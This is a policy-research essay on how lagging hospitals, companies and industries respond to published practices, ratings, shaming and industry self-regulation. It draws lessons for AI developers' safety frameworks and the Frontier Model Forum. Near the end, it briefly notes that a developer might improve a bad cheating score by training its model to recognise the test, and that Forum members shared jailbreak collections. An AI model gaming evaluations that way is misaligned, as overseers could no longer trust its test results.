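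The campaign began recruiting through the American College of Cardiology, whose representatives in each state approached cardiologists and hospital managers. According to Bradley and colleagues, a hospital joined by having its chief executive fill in an online form committing it to faster treatment. The campaign then supplied a toolkit, online seminars, newsletters with success stories, workshops at the main cardiology conferences and an online community. Hospitals that had not joined could use all of these too.

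The organisers also surveyed hospitals as they joined, which shows how far the practices had spread before the campaign began working with them. Of the 915 hospitals enrolled by June 2007, 797 had answered. *Contemporary evidence* reports that only 30.4% of these used at least four of the five key procedures, such as summoning the whole treatment team with one phone call, and 9.3% used none. These hospitals were already working to a national 90-minute target, and their chief executives had cared enough to sign up, but knowing the target had not been enough to make most of them reorganise.

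Treatment did become much faster, but the campaign offered help to every hospital, so there was no comparison group. Medicare's requirements were also tightening during the same period. According to *Financial impact of reducing door-to-balloon time in ST-elevation myocardial infarction*, a hospital that did not submit data on the quality of its care lost 0.4% of its Medicare payments, and 99% of hospitals submitted. The voluntary campaign attracted about seven in ten of the hospitals it was meant for. Submitting data is much easier than reorganising an emergency department, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they do suggest that a small penalty can bring in the last few hundred organisations that don't respond to an invitation.

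The campaign needed less organisational support than Keystone, probably because of the practices themselves. An emergency doctor who reads that one phone call is faster than several knows at once what to change. The hospital also times every patient's treatment, so it learns within weeks whether the change worked. Preventing infections requires many people to be careful every day, and a lapse may have no visible result. Practices like the single phone call can spread fairly well through written descriptions. Even so, the organisers wanted a chief executive's signature, and one of the five procedures was prompt feedback to staff on their times.

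### Learning in groups

Keystone was a quality-improvement collaborative, in which teams from several hospitals work on the same problem, try changes, measure the results and share what they learn. Thousands of hospitals have taken part in such collaboratives, so the evidence extends well beyond Keystone.

Quality improvement collaboratives have had positive but modest results. *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era*, the report of an international commission, summarises reviews of studies mainly from rich countries, which found that collaboratives helped most when there was a clear gap between evidence and practice on a straightforward aspect of care. It rated the evidence from poorer countries as low in quality. In *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives lead to better outcomes?*, Zamboni, Baker and colleagues (2020) note that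 earlier reviews found improvements in the results that collaboratives aimed at, but did little to explore why some worked better than others. Carter, Ozieranski and colleagues (2014) are more sceptical, and describe the evidence as "equivocal" in *How collaborative are quality improvement collaboratives*, a study of 24 English hospitals that worked together on stroke care.

Keystone's fame may therefore mislead people about what collaboratives usually achieve. People know about it because its results were exceptional, and like the top hospital in a league table, it may owe some of them to luck. A copy will usually do worse even if the copiers make no mistakes. Michigan may also be unusual. In *What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?*, McGowan, Martin and colleagues (2023) call the evidence on collaboratives in general mixed, but they studied another statewide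 programme in Michigan that had sustained improvements in several medical specialties over a long period.

The cost is also uncertain. The review *Costs and economic evaluations of Quality Improvement Collaboratives in healthcare* found only eight studies reporting what these programmes cost or whether they were worth it. Staff time is a large part of the cost, and a hospital that is already short of ward staff may find it hardest to spare a nurse manager for half a day a week. There is a hint of this in Keystone, where 27 of the 34 Michigan hospitals that did not take part had fewer than 100 beds.

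### Publishing hospitals' results

Publishing results works differently from publishing methods. In theory, patients choose the better hospitals, and the worse ones improve to win them back. A hospital may also improve because it dislikes looking bad.

The best test comes from Wisconsin, where in 2001 a group of employers that bought health care together published QualityCounts, a report rating 24 hospitals in and around Madison on deaths and complications. The report listed the hospitals in order of performance. The employers sent it to their staff and had it inserted in the local newspaper. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared these hospitals with the state's other general hospitals, which they randomly assigned to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. After exclusions,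 115 hospitals remained in the study.

About nine months later, the researchers asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve:

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average number in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Share of hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |

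The bottom row is the most relevant to laggards. Hospitals with private reports knew just as much about their own poor results, but most did not act on them. The effect was also narrow. Hospitals in all three groups focused most of their general improvement work on the same areas, such as pain control and preventing falls, and differed only in the areas the report covered.

*Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) examined patient outcomes two years after the report. Of the eight hospitals in the public group that had started with worse-than-expected maternity scores, only one still had such a score. A third of the low scorers with private reports had improved, as had slightly more than a third of those with no report. At the no-report rate, about three of the eight would have improved without publicity, so publicity might account for about four of the seven improvements.

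Four hospitals provide little evidence on which to base a policy, and the study has other weaknesses. The 24 hospitals in the public report were not randomly selected, and the employers may already have been pressing them to improve. Hospitals described their own activities in the first survey, though the later results came from state records. In an alternative analysis that adjusted for hospital size, publicly and privately rated hospitals improved equally. The difference returned when the researchers left out one large hospital whose score had fallen, which makes it hard to be confident in the result.

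Fear for their reputation was apparently enough to make the hospitals improve, even though they lost little business. The researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift towards the better hospitals. More than 85% of doctors in the area belonged to groups tied to a particular hospital, so many patients would have had to change doctors to change hospitals. The hospitals expected the report to affect their image but not their share of patients.

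Low-scoring hospitals in the public group were also the most likely to question the report's data, much as staff in some English units had dismissed their own infection counts. The Wisconsin hospitals improved anyway. The newspaper had already printed their scores, and they were expecting another report in two years.

After the publicity, a statewide group of maternity-care providers began teaching hospitals how to prevent and treat bleeding after birth, and the employers set up a fund for improvement projects. The scores showed the worst hospitals where they needed to improve, and because such bleeding was a familiar medical problem, they could learn existing solutions from others.

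Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied hospital report cards in eleven American communities and found that some prompted improvement, while others achieved less because employers and hospitals disagreed about what to measure and whether to publish it. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies had found inconsistent effects. *Perceived barriers to effective implementation of public reporting of hospital performance data*, an Australian study, cites reviews suggesting that public reporting prompts hospitals to make changes but has an uncertain effect on patients' health. Public reporting can also do harm, for example when doctors avoid very sick patients to protect their scores.

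### What a published AI safety document carries

In none of these cases did a written description of good practice do the work alone. At least four other things helped in hospitals, and a published safety framework supplies them unevenly:

| | In hospitals | In a published AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A common definition, regular counts and comparison with peers | Plans for testing models, which differ between companies |
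| Coaching | Calls, meetings, toolkits and advice from peers | None |
| Authority | A chief executive's commitment and a nurse's power to stop a doctor | A description of who should have it |
| Money | Grants, staff time and supplies | At most, a promise to provide resources |

Frameworks do best on commitment. A company that publishes one makes a commitment similar to that of the chief executive who signed the Keystone letter, but to a much larger audience. Most of the policies that METR examined set conditions for stopping a model's development. But a Keystone nurse could use her authority the afternoon she received it, on an ordinary patient and in front of colleagues, while a safety officer's power to delay a model may go unused for years, until the first expensive disagreement.

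Measurement is a bigger gap between hospitals and AI developers. Keystone's hospitals counted infections using the same definition and a surveillance system that Congress had paid for. AI frameworks describe tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability, which is more like checking whether a patient has a central line than counting infections, and companies run these tests in their own ways. Gray Swan's cheating rates come closer to what the hospitals had, since a developer can see whether its next model does better. A Keystone for AI would add a monthly call on which OpenAI's engineers explained how they got their rate so low, but OpenAI has obvious commercial reasons not to hold one.

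Coaching is possible, though. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. One case is weak evidence, and helping to write a framework is much less than helping to carry it out. Still, a company with much less money than OpenAI or Google could use that sort of help more readily than another example of good practice.

The English experience suggests that laggards might catch up without coaching if they face sustained pressure from several directions. Hospitals took most of a decade to do so, with mandatory reporting and inspection during that time, and they were copying precautions that researchers had already shown to work. The nearest equivalent in AI is governance, where good provisions already exist. There is not yet a comparable list of precautions to copy for analysing and measuring catastrophic risk.

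## How companies respond to praise and blame in public ratings

Wisconsin hospitals with poor maternity scores improved after a newspaper printed their results, even though they lost few patients. That fits the premise that poor performers have a reason to improve when their results are public, but the evidence came from only eight hospitals. Rating agencies have graded thousands of companies on matters such as pollution and charity, and researchers have compared the grades with what the companies did next.

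### Why a company might care

Embarrassment alone may make a company respond to a poor rating, before anyone has taken their money elsewhere. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) describes embarrassment as a threat to legitimacy, the general belief that a company behaves acceptably, and managers may act to protect that belief.

Investors sometimes sell their shares when a company's rating falls. In 2006, KLD Research & Analytics, which rated companies for socially minded investors, lowered its rating of Coca-Cola over labour and environmental practices in developing countries. The American pension fund TIAA-CREF then sold more than $50 million of Coca-Cola shares. Customers can leave too. Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, cites evidence that BP's sales and profit margins fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers. He also cites a study in which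 workers who learned about the dangers of their jobs wanted higher pay and were more likely to quit.

Recruits matter most to organisations that compete for talent. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, recount how American law schools first denounced the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, then worked to climb them because prospective students and employers used them to compare schools. It was less clear that this work benefited the students.

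Managers may also worry about regulators. According to Chatterji and Toffel, government agencies and campaigners watch a company more closely once it has paid a fine, and a bad public rating could plausibly attract the same attention.

Few companies face all of these pressures. A firm that sells steel to other firms has no retail customers to lose, and a family-owned firm doesn't need to worry about its share price.

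### Rating hundreds more companies

Raters usually choose whom to rate, which makes the effect of a rating hard to isolate. If an agency rates notorious polluters, they may clean up because of their existing notoriety rather than the rating. Chatterji and Toffel found a case where this problem was small. KLD had rated mainly large American companies since 1991. In 2001 it added every member of the Russell 1000, an index of the largest public companies, and in 2003 it added the next 2,000. KLD selected these companies by size, and they had no say in being rated.

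KLD looked for seven environmental strengths, such as recycling, and seven concerns, such as hazardous waste. Chatterji and Toffel counted a company's first rating as poor if it listed at least one concern and no strengths. Their draft covers 653 companies from 1999 to 2004. For each company, they knew how many pounds of toxic chemicals it reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and how many penalties it received under nine federal environmental laws.

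They then used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the poorly rated companies changed after their first rating and subtracted the change over the same years at companies that KLD never rated. This should remove the effects of new technology or stricter rules that affected everyone. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at similar rates without the ratings. Consistent with that, their emissions relative to sales had been changing at similar rates in 1999 and 2000, before KLD rated any of these companies.

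After being rated, the poorly rated companies had emissions about 47% lower than if they had followed the trend among unrated companies. They also received about 43% fewer penalties. Both improvements were significantly larger than those of companies whose first ratings were good or mixed.

The companies that responded were the ones with cheap ways to improve. Chatterji and Toffel reasoned that a company with high emissions per dollar of sales probably still had cheap improvements to make, so they split the sample at each industry's median. In the dirtier half, a poor rating was associated with about 52% lower emissions and 48% fewer penalties than at similar unrated companies. In the cleaner half, a poor rating had no detectable effect. The published article, *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), also considers companies that expected to gain more from improving, such as those in heavily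 regulated industries.

Some emissions cuts take very little effort. Sharkey and Bromley list examples from companies' reports to the EPA. One electronics firm reduced its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemical firm had shift supervisors walk around every four hours to look for leaks.

Powers, Blackman and colleagues found a similar result in India. In *Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?*, they studied the country's largest pulp and paper plants after an environmental project had graded them. Dirty plants cut their pollution significantly, but cleaner ones did not.

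The American figures may be too large. KLD used emissions data as one input, so a company might get a poor rating after an unusually dirty year, and its emissions might then return to normal without any effort. The researchers also added up pounds of chemicals without weighting them by toxicity, so a company that switched to a smaller amount of a more toxic chemical would have looked cleaner.

### When competitors have ratings too

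Sharkey and Bromley used the same expansion of KLD's ratings to look for spillover, meaning improvement by unrated companies. They studied 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and identified each one's closest competitors by comparing the product descriptions in their annual filings. They tracked how each company's toxic emissions changed as KLD rated more of its competitors.

On average, unrated companies did not respond, but this average hid a difference between industries. Sharkey and Bromley counted mining, oil, paper, chemicals, refining, metals and utilities as highly regulated. As more of their competitors received ratings, companies responded as follows:

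| Company's own rating | Less regulated industries | Highly regulated industries |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | No detectable response | Cut emissions |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Cut emissions | Cut emissions |
| None | No detectable response | Cut emissions |

Poorly rated companies in lightly regulated industries, the companies campaigners would most like to reach, did not respond to their competitors' ratings. Competition had a similar effect to regulation, in that poorly rated companies responded only in competitive industries. Unrated companies did not respond in either competitive or uncompetitive industries.

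Companies with no rating may have cleaned up because they expected KLD to rate them next, or because they learned from competitors that were improving. Sharkey told the Chicago Booth Review (2015) that "it was a shock to these firms" to see so many competitors rated. Neither explanation accounts for why only regulated companies responded, unless regulation gave them more to fear from looking worse than their peers.

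The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Across the whole sample, each extra percentage point in the share of competitors that were rated was associated with 6.6% lower emissions. At that rate, ten extra points would roughly halve a company's emissions, which is hard to believe. The size of the estimate may partly reflect the researchers' use of a logarithmic scale, on which going from 1,000 pounds to nothing counts as a bigger drop than going from a million pounds to 100,000. A few companies that stopped reporting any emissions could therefore have produced much of the estimate. Chatterji and Toffel used the same scale, so their percentages need the same caution.

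Companies also reported their own emissions and might have lied. Sharkey and Bromley checked whether the apparent improvements were smaller in states that inspected more facilities, where lying was riskier, and found they were not. The check is fairly weak, since they used 2009 inspection rates for the state where each company had its headquarters, not the states where it had factories.

In Sharkey and Bromley's study, companies with poor ratings cut their emissions more than unrated companies did, but so did companies with better ratings, and the two reductions did not differ significantly. This complicates the case that blame leads companies to improve, and it differs from Chatterji and Toffel's finding of a clear gap between the two groups. Most of the better-rated companies in Sharkey and Bromley's sample had neutral ratings, with neither strengths nor concerns, so their reduction wasn't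 a response to praise. Perhaps companies improve when they learn that someone has started watching, whatever rating they receive.

### Praise that backfired

Companies that receive praise may also stop improving, or even get worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, by the business professors Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, summarises their study of KLD's early ratings of corporate giving. In the early 1990s, KLD rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profits to charity. One of KLD's founders hoped that companies without the label would give more to earn it.

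Companies that KLD labeled generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from a little over 2% of profits to about 1.5%, while companies below the threshold for the label carried on as before. The study covered 379 companies, according to BYU Marriott (2022), the business school where Lewis and Carlos work. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the generous companies had given more than the others for many years before KLD rated them.

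Lewis and Carlos think the label revealed something to shareholders that managers would have preferred to keep quiet. The prevailing belief at the time was that companies existed to earn money for their owners, so a prize for generosity could look like proof of waste. Managers may also have feared that a reputation for virtue would bring extra scrutiny. Their fears had some basis, because analysts and large investors did mark down companies with favourable ratings, though only later.

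This finding covers one kind of behaviour in one period. Lewis and Carlos don't expect the same drop in giving today, but they expect similarly surprising results wherever people disagree about whether the praised behaviour is good.

Praise can also make a good example harder for other companies to see and copy. In other work on sustainability, Carlos and Lewis found that well-rated companies sometimes stop mentioning their good ratings for fear of criticism. The Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability describes one company that advertised its place in a sustainability index for several years and then said nothing about it for two. Lewis advised campaigners to work with industry leaders, because outrage can drive them into silence.

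### Upgrades and downgrades

A larger and more recent study, *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023), examined the effects of 4,679 changes in MSCI's ratings of 3,665 American companies between 2013 and 2020. ESG ratings assess how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters, and MSCI is the agency that took over KLD's ratings.

Two years after a company's rating was downgraded, funds with an ESG mandate held 13.1% less of its stock than before, and two years after an upgrade they held 17.1% more. Share prices fell by about 2.4% in the year after a downgrade. But these funds owned less than 0.1% of the average company, so even a large change in their holdings involved little of its stock.

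Companies' environmental and social practices did not change significantly after either upgrades or downgrades, but their governance improved after a downgrade and slipped after an upgrade. Berg and colleagues speculate that governance reforms are cheaper and less controversial, which would fit Chatterji and Toffel's finding that companies make the cheap improvements.

The governance result could instead reflect scoring errors, because MSCI produced both the governance scores and the ratings. If its analysts mistakenly scored a company's governance too low, the mistake could cause a downgrade, and the score would recover once they corrected it. Toxic emissions are a better outcome measure because MSCI doesn't produce the emissions data.

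Companies may also respond more when bad news is specific. Berg and colleagues contrast their result with that of Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, who found that companies in many countries improved their environmental and social practices after negative news coverage of them. Managers learn much more about what angered people and what to fix from a story about a polluted river than from a one-step drop in an overall grade.

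Raters also have to be willing to publish bad news. MIT Sloan describes research by Berg and colleagues on warranted ESG downgrades that never went through. Downgraded companies' shares fell by an average of 2.8% over the following year, but investors got no signal when a downgrade was missing. The researchers estimated that a missing downgrade saved a $10 billion company from losing $300 million to $400 million in value in the following months, which gives companies a strong reason to argue with their raters.

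### Naming workplaces that broke the rules

The strongest evidence on how companies respond to blame comes from workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules in much of the United States, but it and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the workplaces they covered in 2016. Under a standard rule that OSHA adopted in May 2009, its regional offices sent a press release to local newspapers and the trade press when an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

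A few weeks earlier, one of the regions that already worked this way had publicized $73,275 in fines against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. The press release described the plant's missing guardrails and unsafe wiring, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

The cutoff let Johnson separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a dangerous workplace. A factory with $39,000 in fines is probably much like one with $41,000, but only the second gets a press release. OSHA did not publicize the cutoff, so employers had no obvious reason to negotiate their fines down to just below it. Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of each fined factory, and compared what OSHA's later inspections found near factories just above the cutoff and near those just below it.

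After a press release about one workplace, its neighbours had 73% fewer violations, or about 1.7 fewer each. They also seem to have had fewer serious accidents. By comparison, the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that an OSHA inspection typically reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. The published version, Johnson (2020), estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so the finding that a press release has a much larger effect than an inspection is safer to rely on than any exact ratio.

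Workplaces near a publicized offender improved only in areas where unions were strong, whether or not they had a union themselves. Johnson measured union strength by the share of local workers in unions and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. He concludes that workers with bargaining power used the bad news to demand safer conditions, and that employers improved to avoid such demands. If employers had improved only because they learned that OSHA was issuing large fines, workplaces in areas with weak unions should have improved too.

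Each press release also named an employer that an inspector had already visited and fined. A campaigner who cannot inspect or fine companies might get a weaker response. An earlier study of water pollution that Johnson cites found that inspections ending in a fine reduced violations statewide, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect.

### Which one moves the floor?

No study put praise and blame head to head by assigning each at random, so the comparison has to run across different companies, decades and kinds of behaviour:

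| Study | Publicity | Weaker companies | Stronger companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Toffel | First environmental rating | Cut emissions, if it was cheap | No detectable change |
| Sharkey and Bromley | First environmental rating | Cut emissions | Cut emissions by a similar amount |
| Powers and colleagues | Grades for paper plants | Cut pollution | No significant change |
| Lewis and Carlos | Label for generosity | No response | Gave about 25% less |
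| Berg and colleagues | Change in ESG rating | Better governance after a downgrade | Worse governance after an upgrade |
| Johnson | Press release about an offender | Neighbours broke fewer rules, if unions were strong | Not studied |

Exposing the worst companies has a much better record of improving laggards than praising the best. In the one study that offered companies a favourable label, those without it made no effort to earn it. This doesn't show that praise never works, because praising companies for charity was controversial and most could do well without the label. A label would have more effect if customers or employers required it.

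Even so, none of these studies measured how the worst company performed. They report averages for groups of poorly rated companies, and the worst company in a group may have done nothing. A company that emits ten times as much as its typical competitor and then halves its emissions still emits five times as much. The dirtier half of Chatterji and Toffel's sample improved most, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about the very dirtiest companies.

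Praise and blame also differ in how reliable they are. Sharkey and Bromley cite research showing that KLD's environmental concerns matched companies' performance better than its strengths did. A rater can often confirm a spill or a fine from public records. Checking that a recycling programme is as good as the company claims takes more work, so it is easier for a company to earn praise by describing itself well.

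Companies that improved after public blame usually had a cheap way to do so and faced someone who could cause them problems. Wisconsin hospitals improved with little such threat, but they were treating local people and competing with neighbours they knew. Embarrassment alone seems to have less effect on a chemical company in a lightly regulated industry.

### From chemical plants to AI developers

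American companies must report their toxic emissions by law and can be fined for misreporting them. AI developers have no equivalent figure to report, and they can raise their grade in a rating based on documents just by writing a better policy.

Bams and Kroft (2023) found that ESG ratings led investors to highly rated companies with low sustainable performance, because promised improvements can be up to 15 years away. High ratings also made it cheaper for these companies to raise money, which gave them a reason to inflate their ratings. A safety framework is mostly a set of promises about future models, so it is exposed to the same problem. Gray Swan's cheating rates are closer to the emissions data, since a developer could only improve a bad score by changing its model or by training it to recognise the test.

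With only about a dozen frontier developers, it would also be hard to tell whether a bad grade had caused an improvement. The small number does let journalists and regulators follow every one of them. Smaller developers that nobody rates are more worrying because, if they behave like the unrated companies in Sharkey and Bromley's study, they will respond to their rivals' grades only where they face serious regulation.

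Companies that receive a bad grade would probably make the cheap improvements first, such as publishing test results on time. Protecting a model from theft by a government's hackers costs far more, and a bad grade alone is less likely to persuade a company to do it.

AI researchers may be the closest equivalent to Johnson's strong unions. They are scarce and other companies want to hire them, so a developer with an embarrassing grade may face pressure from them before it faces any from customers. That pressure is weakest at companies whose staff think the dangers are exaggerated.

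Praise for caution can hurt a developer because people in the industry disagree about how much caution is sensible. If a developer is praised for delaying a model, some customers and recruits will like it more, but its investors may take the praise as proof that it is falling behind. Shareholders in the early 1990s similarly took a prize for generosity as a sign that managers were giving away their money.

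## Voluntary industry programmes and the companies that lag behind

A developer that ignores a bad grade may lose little if the public judges all AI companies together, because it can free ride on its competitors' good practice. Trade associations in older industries have tried to solve this problem by writing a code of conduct that every member must adopt. American chemical companies and nuclear operators each did this after a disaster, and the nuclear programme seems to have worked much better.

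### Free riding and adverse selection

Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when one company behaves badly. Companies therefore share an interest in good practice, but each would rather let the others pay for it.

Suppose ten chemical companies can each spend $10 million a year on preventing accidents. Each company's spending raises public trust in the industry, and that added trust is worth $3 million a year to each of the ten. If all ten pay, each company receives $30 million in benefits and is $20 million better off. But a company that stops paying saves $10 million and loses only $3 million, so it gains $7 million by free riding. The other nine have the same incentive, and if all ten stop paying, each loses the $20 million net gain.

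A penalty of more than $7 million would remove the temptation. A very large company might pay even without a penalty, because it receives so much of the benefit itself. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, give the chemical company Du Pont as an example.

A badge for members also creates adverse selection, where the companies most eager to join are the ones the badge should exclude. A company with a poor record gains much more from a badge than one with an excellent record, which gains little because its customers already trust it. If nobody checks members' conduct, a company with a poor record can join for little more than the fee. Companies that join in good faith may also adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts.

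### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found such codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

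The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, promised to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices covering pollution, workers' safety, emergencies and dealings with suppliers.

The code listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each year, companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done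 so by the time of the study.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members among about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that factories reported to the Environmental Protection Agency and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as were those that made little besides chemicals, and these companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to belong. This looks like adverse selection, though the 1990 pattern may only reflect existing membership in an association that was more than a century old. The companies that joined over the next six years are a better test, and they too were dirtier than those that stayed out. However,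 King and Lenox saw no sign of dirty companies rushing to join or clean ones leaving. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, perhaps by drawing attention to them. But factories had begun reporting their emissions only in 1987, so the new scrutiny could have pushed non-members to improve even without Responsible Care.

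The evidence that members improved no faster than others is stronger than the evidence that they improved more slowly. One version of the analysis, which relied on companies that joined or left after 1990, produced an estimate too imprecise to rule out chance. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, so a simple comparison could make the programme look worse than it was. To correct for this, they used factors that influenced a company's decision to join but would not directly affect pollution at a given plant, such as the features of the company's other plants. Even with this correction, they also found that membership made pollution worse. Vidovic,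 Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a wider dispute about voluntary programmes, with some researchers finding large reductions in pollution and others finding none.

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about safety at work. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* found that Responsible Care reduced accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. One possible reason is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its emissions mostly harm its neighbours. A member would then have a selfish reason to use what it learned about preventing explosions, even if nobody checked.

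The association eventually stopped relying on self-assessment. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that from 2005 every participant needed certification from an independent third party. According to a federal government report that Andrew King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme "achieve its promise". A comparison of members' emissions before and after the change would be stronger evidence of success. Certification is also limited when a code requires procedures rather than results, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction plan without learning whether its waste fell by 1% or 50%.

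### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year. Membership is voluntary in theory, but all the operators have belonged continuously. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the operators committed themselves to INPO's performance standards and gave it authority to pressure individual members.

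INPO sends teams to inspect each plant. Many of the inspectors have run plants themselves, so they know where to look for problems. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, reports that INPO has 300 staff and about another 60 people on loan from the industry. Borrowing staff also helps good practice spread, because operators who have spent a year or two inspecting other plants bring those plants' methods home.

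INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the chief executives of its member companies but not with the public, so an executive whose plant scores badly has to face colleagues who know about it. During its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. King and Lenox record that INPO twice showed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

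A bad INPO grade also costs a plant money. Plants buy insurance from a company that the industry owns collectively, and World Nuclear News reports that INPO's grade influences the price. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all operators share the bill if an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, an arrangement the commentator Jack Devanney calls a "suicide pact". He also says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

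Reactor performance improved after INPO began its work. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years before the article appeared. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on INPO, judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

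Running time is an imperfect measure of safety. A badly run plant breaks down often, but a plant can also run longer by postponing maintenance. Average running time could have risen because owners learned to refuel reactors faster, or because the worst plants closed. The NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. Because every operator belonged to INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemicals.

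People who agree that INPO worked disagree about why. Claims Journal credits the involvement of chief executives and the frank, private inspections, and rules out federal authority and costly penalties as explanations. Devanney credits the shared accident bill and is scornful of the NRC. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, emphasise the regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". The operators faced all these pressures at once, so the history of one industry can't settle the argument. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on BP's 2010 oil spill, praised INPO as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

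### Shared fate, inspection and penalties

The two programmes differed in several ways that affect free riding:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies | 27 companies |
| Shared fate | One company's accident hurt everyone's reputation | One company's accident hurt everyone's reputation and finances |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Experienced operators visited every plant |
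| Penalty for lagging | Expulsion, which the association never used | Embarrassment among peers, dearer insurance and possible referral to the NRC |

Chemical companies had a shared fate after Bhopal, so a shared fate can't be enough by itself. Their fates were also less closely tied than those of nuclear operators. As King and Lenox point out, a chemical association can protect its members' reputation with good advertising even if pollution stays the same. Advertising wouldn't reduce a nuclear operator's share of an accident bill.

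Inspection and penalties depend on each other. The chemical association could expel members, but it had only their own assessments to go on, so it could hardly tell which ones deserved it. Inspection alone might have produced bad reports that companies ignored. The Australian study *Policing pollution* argues that most companies' willingness to comply may depend on someone forcing the free-riding minority to comply too, because willing companies may stop if they see others getting away with doing nothing.

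Nuclear operators also found it easier than chemical companies did to help one another. Regulation limited competition between them, so an operator lost little by teaching another how to run its reactor better. Chemical companies competed directly, and some of their best methods for cutting waste also cut costs, so sharing them could help a competitor.

INPO's secrecy complicates the case for improving safety through publicity. INPO relies heavily on the fear of looking bad, but only in front of a few dozen executives who understand the grades. Plant staff probably speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. However, the public has to trust an institute that the industry pays for, although the NRC's own inspections provide some check.

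### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body for AI developers, began in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Membership* page, it looks for companies that can build frontier models and have "a proven commitment to AI safety and security".

An entry test of this kind guards against adverse selection, but it also keeps out the companies that most need to improve. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not members. Membership doesn't guarantee similar practice, since the institute graded Anthropic well above Meta, and both are members.

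The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete work is sharing information. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers and dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, which would give companies that lag behind material they can use as well as an example to follow.

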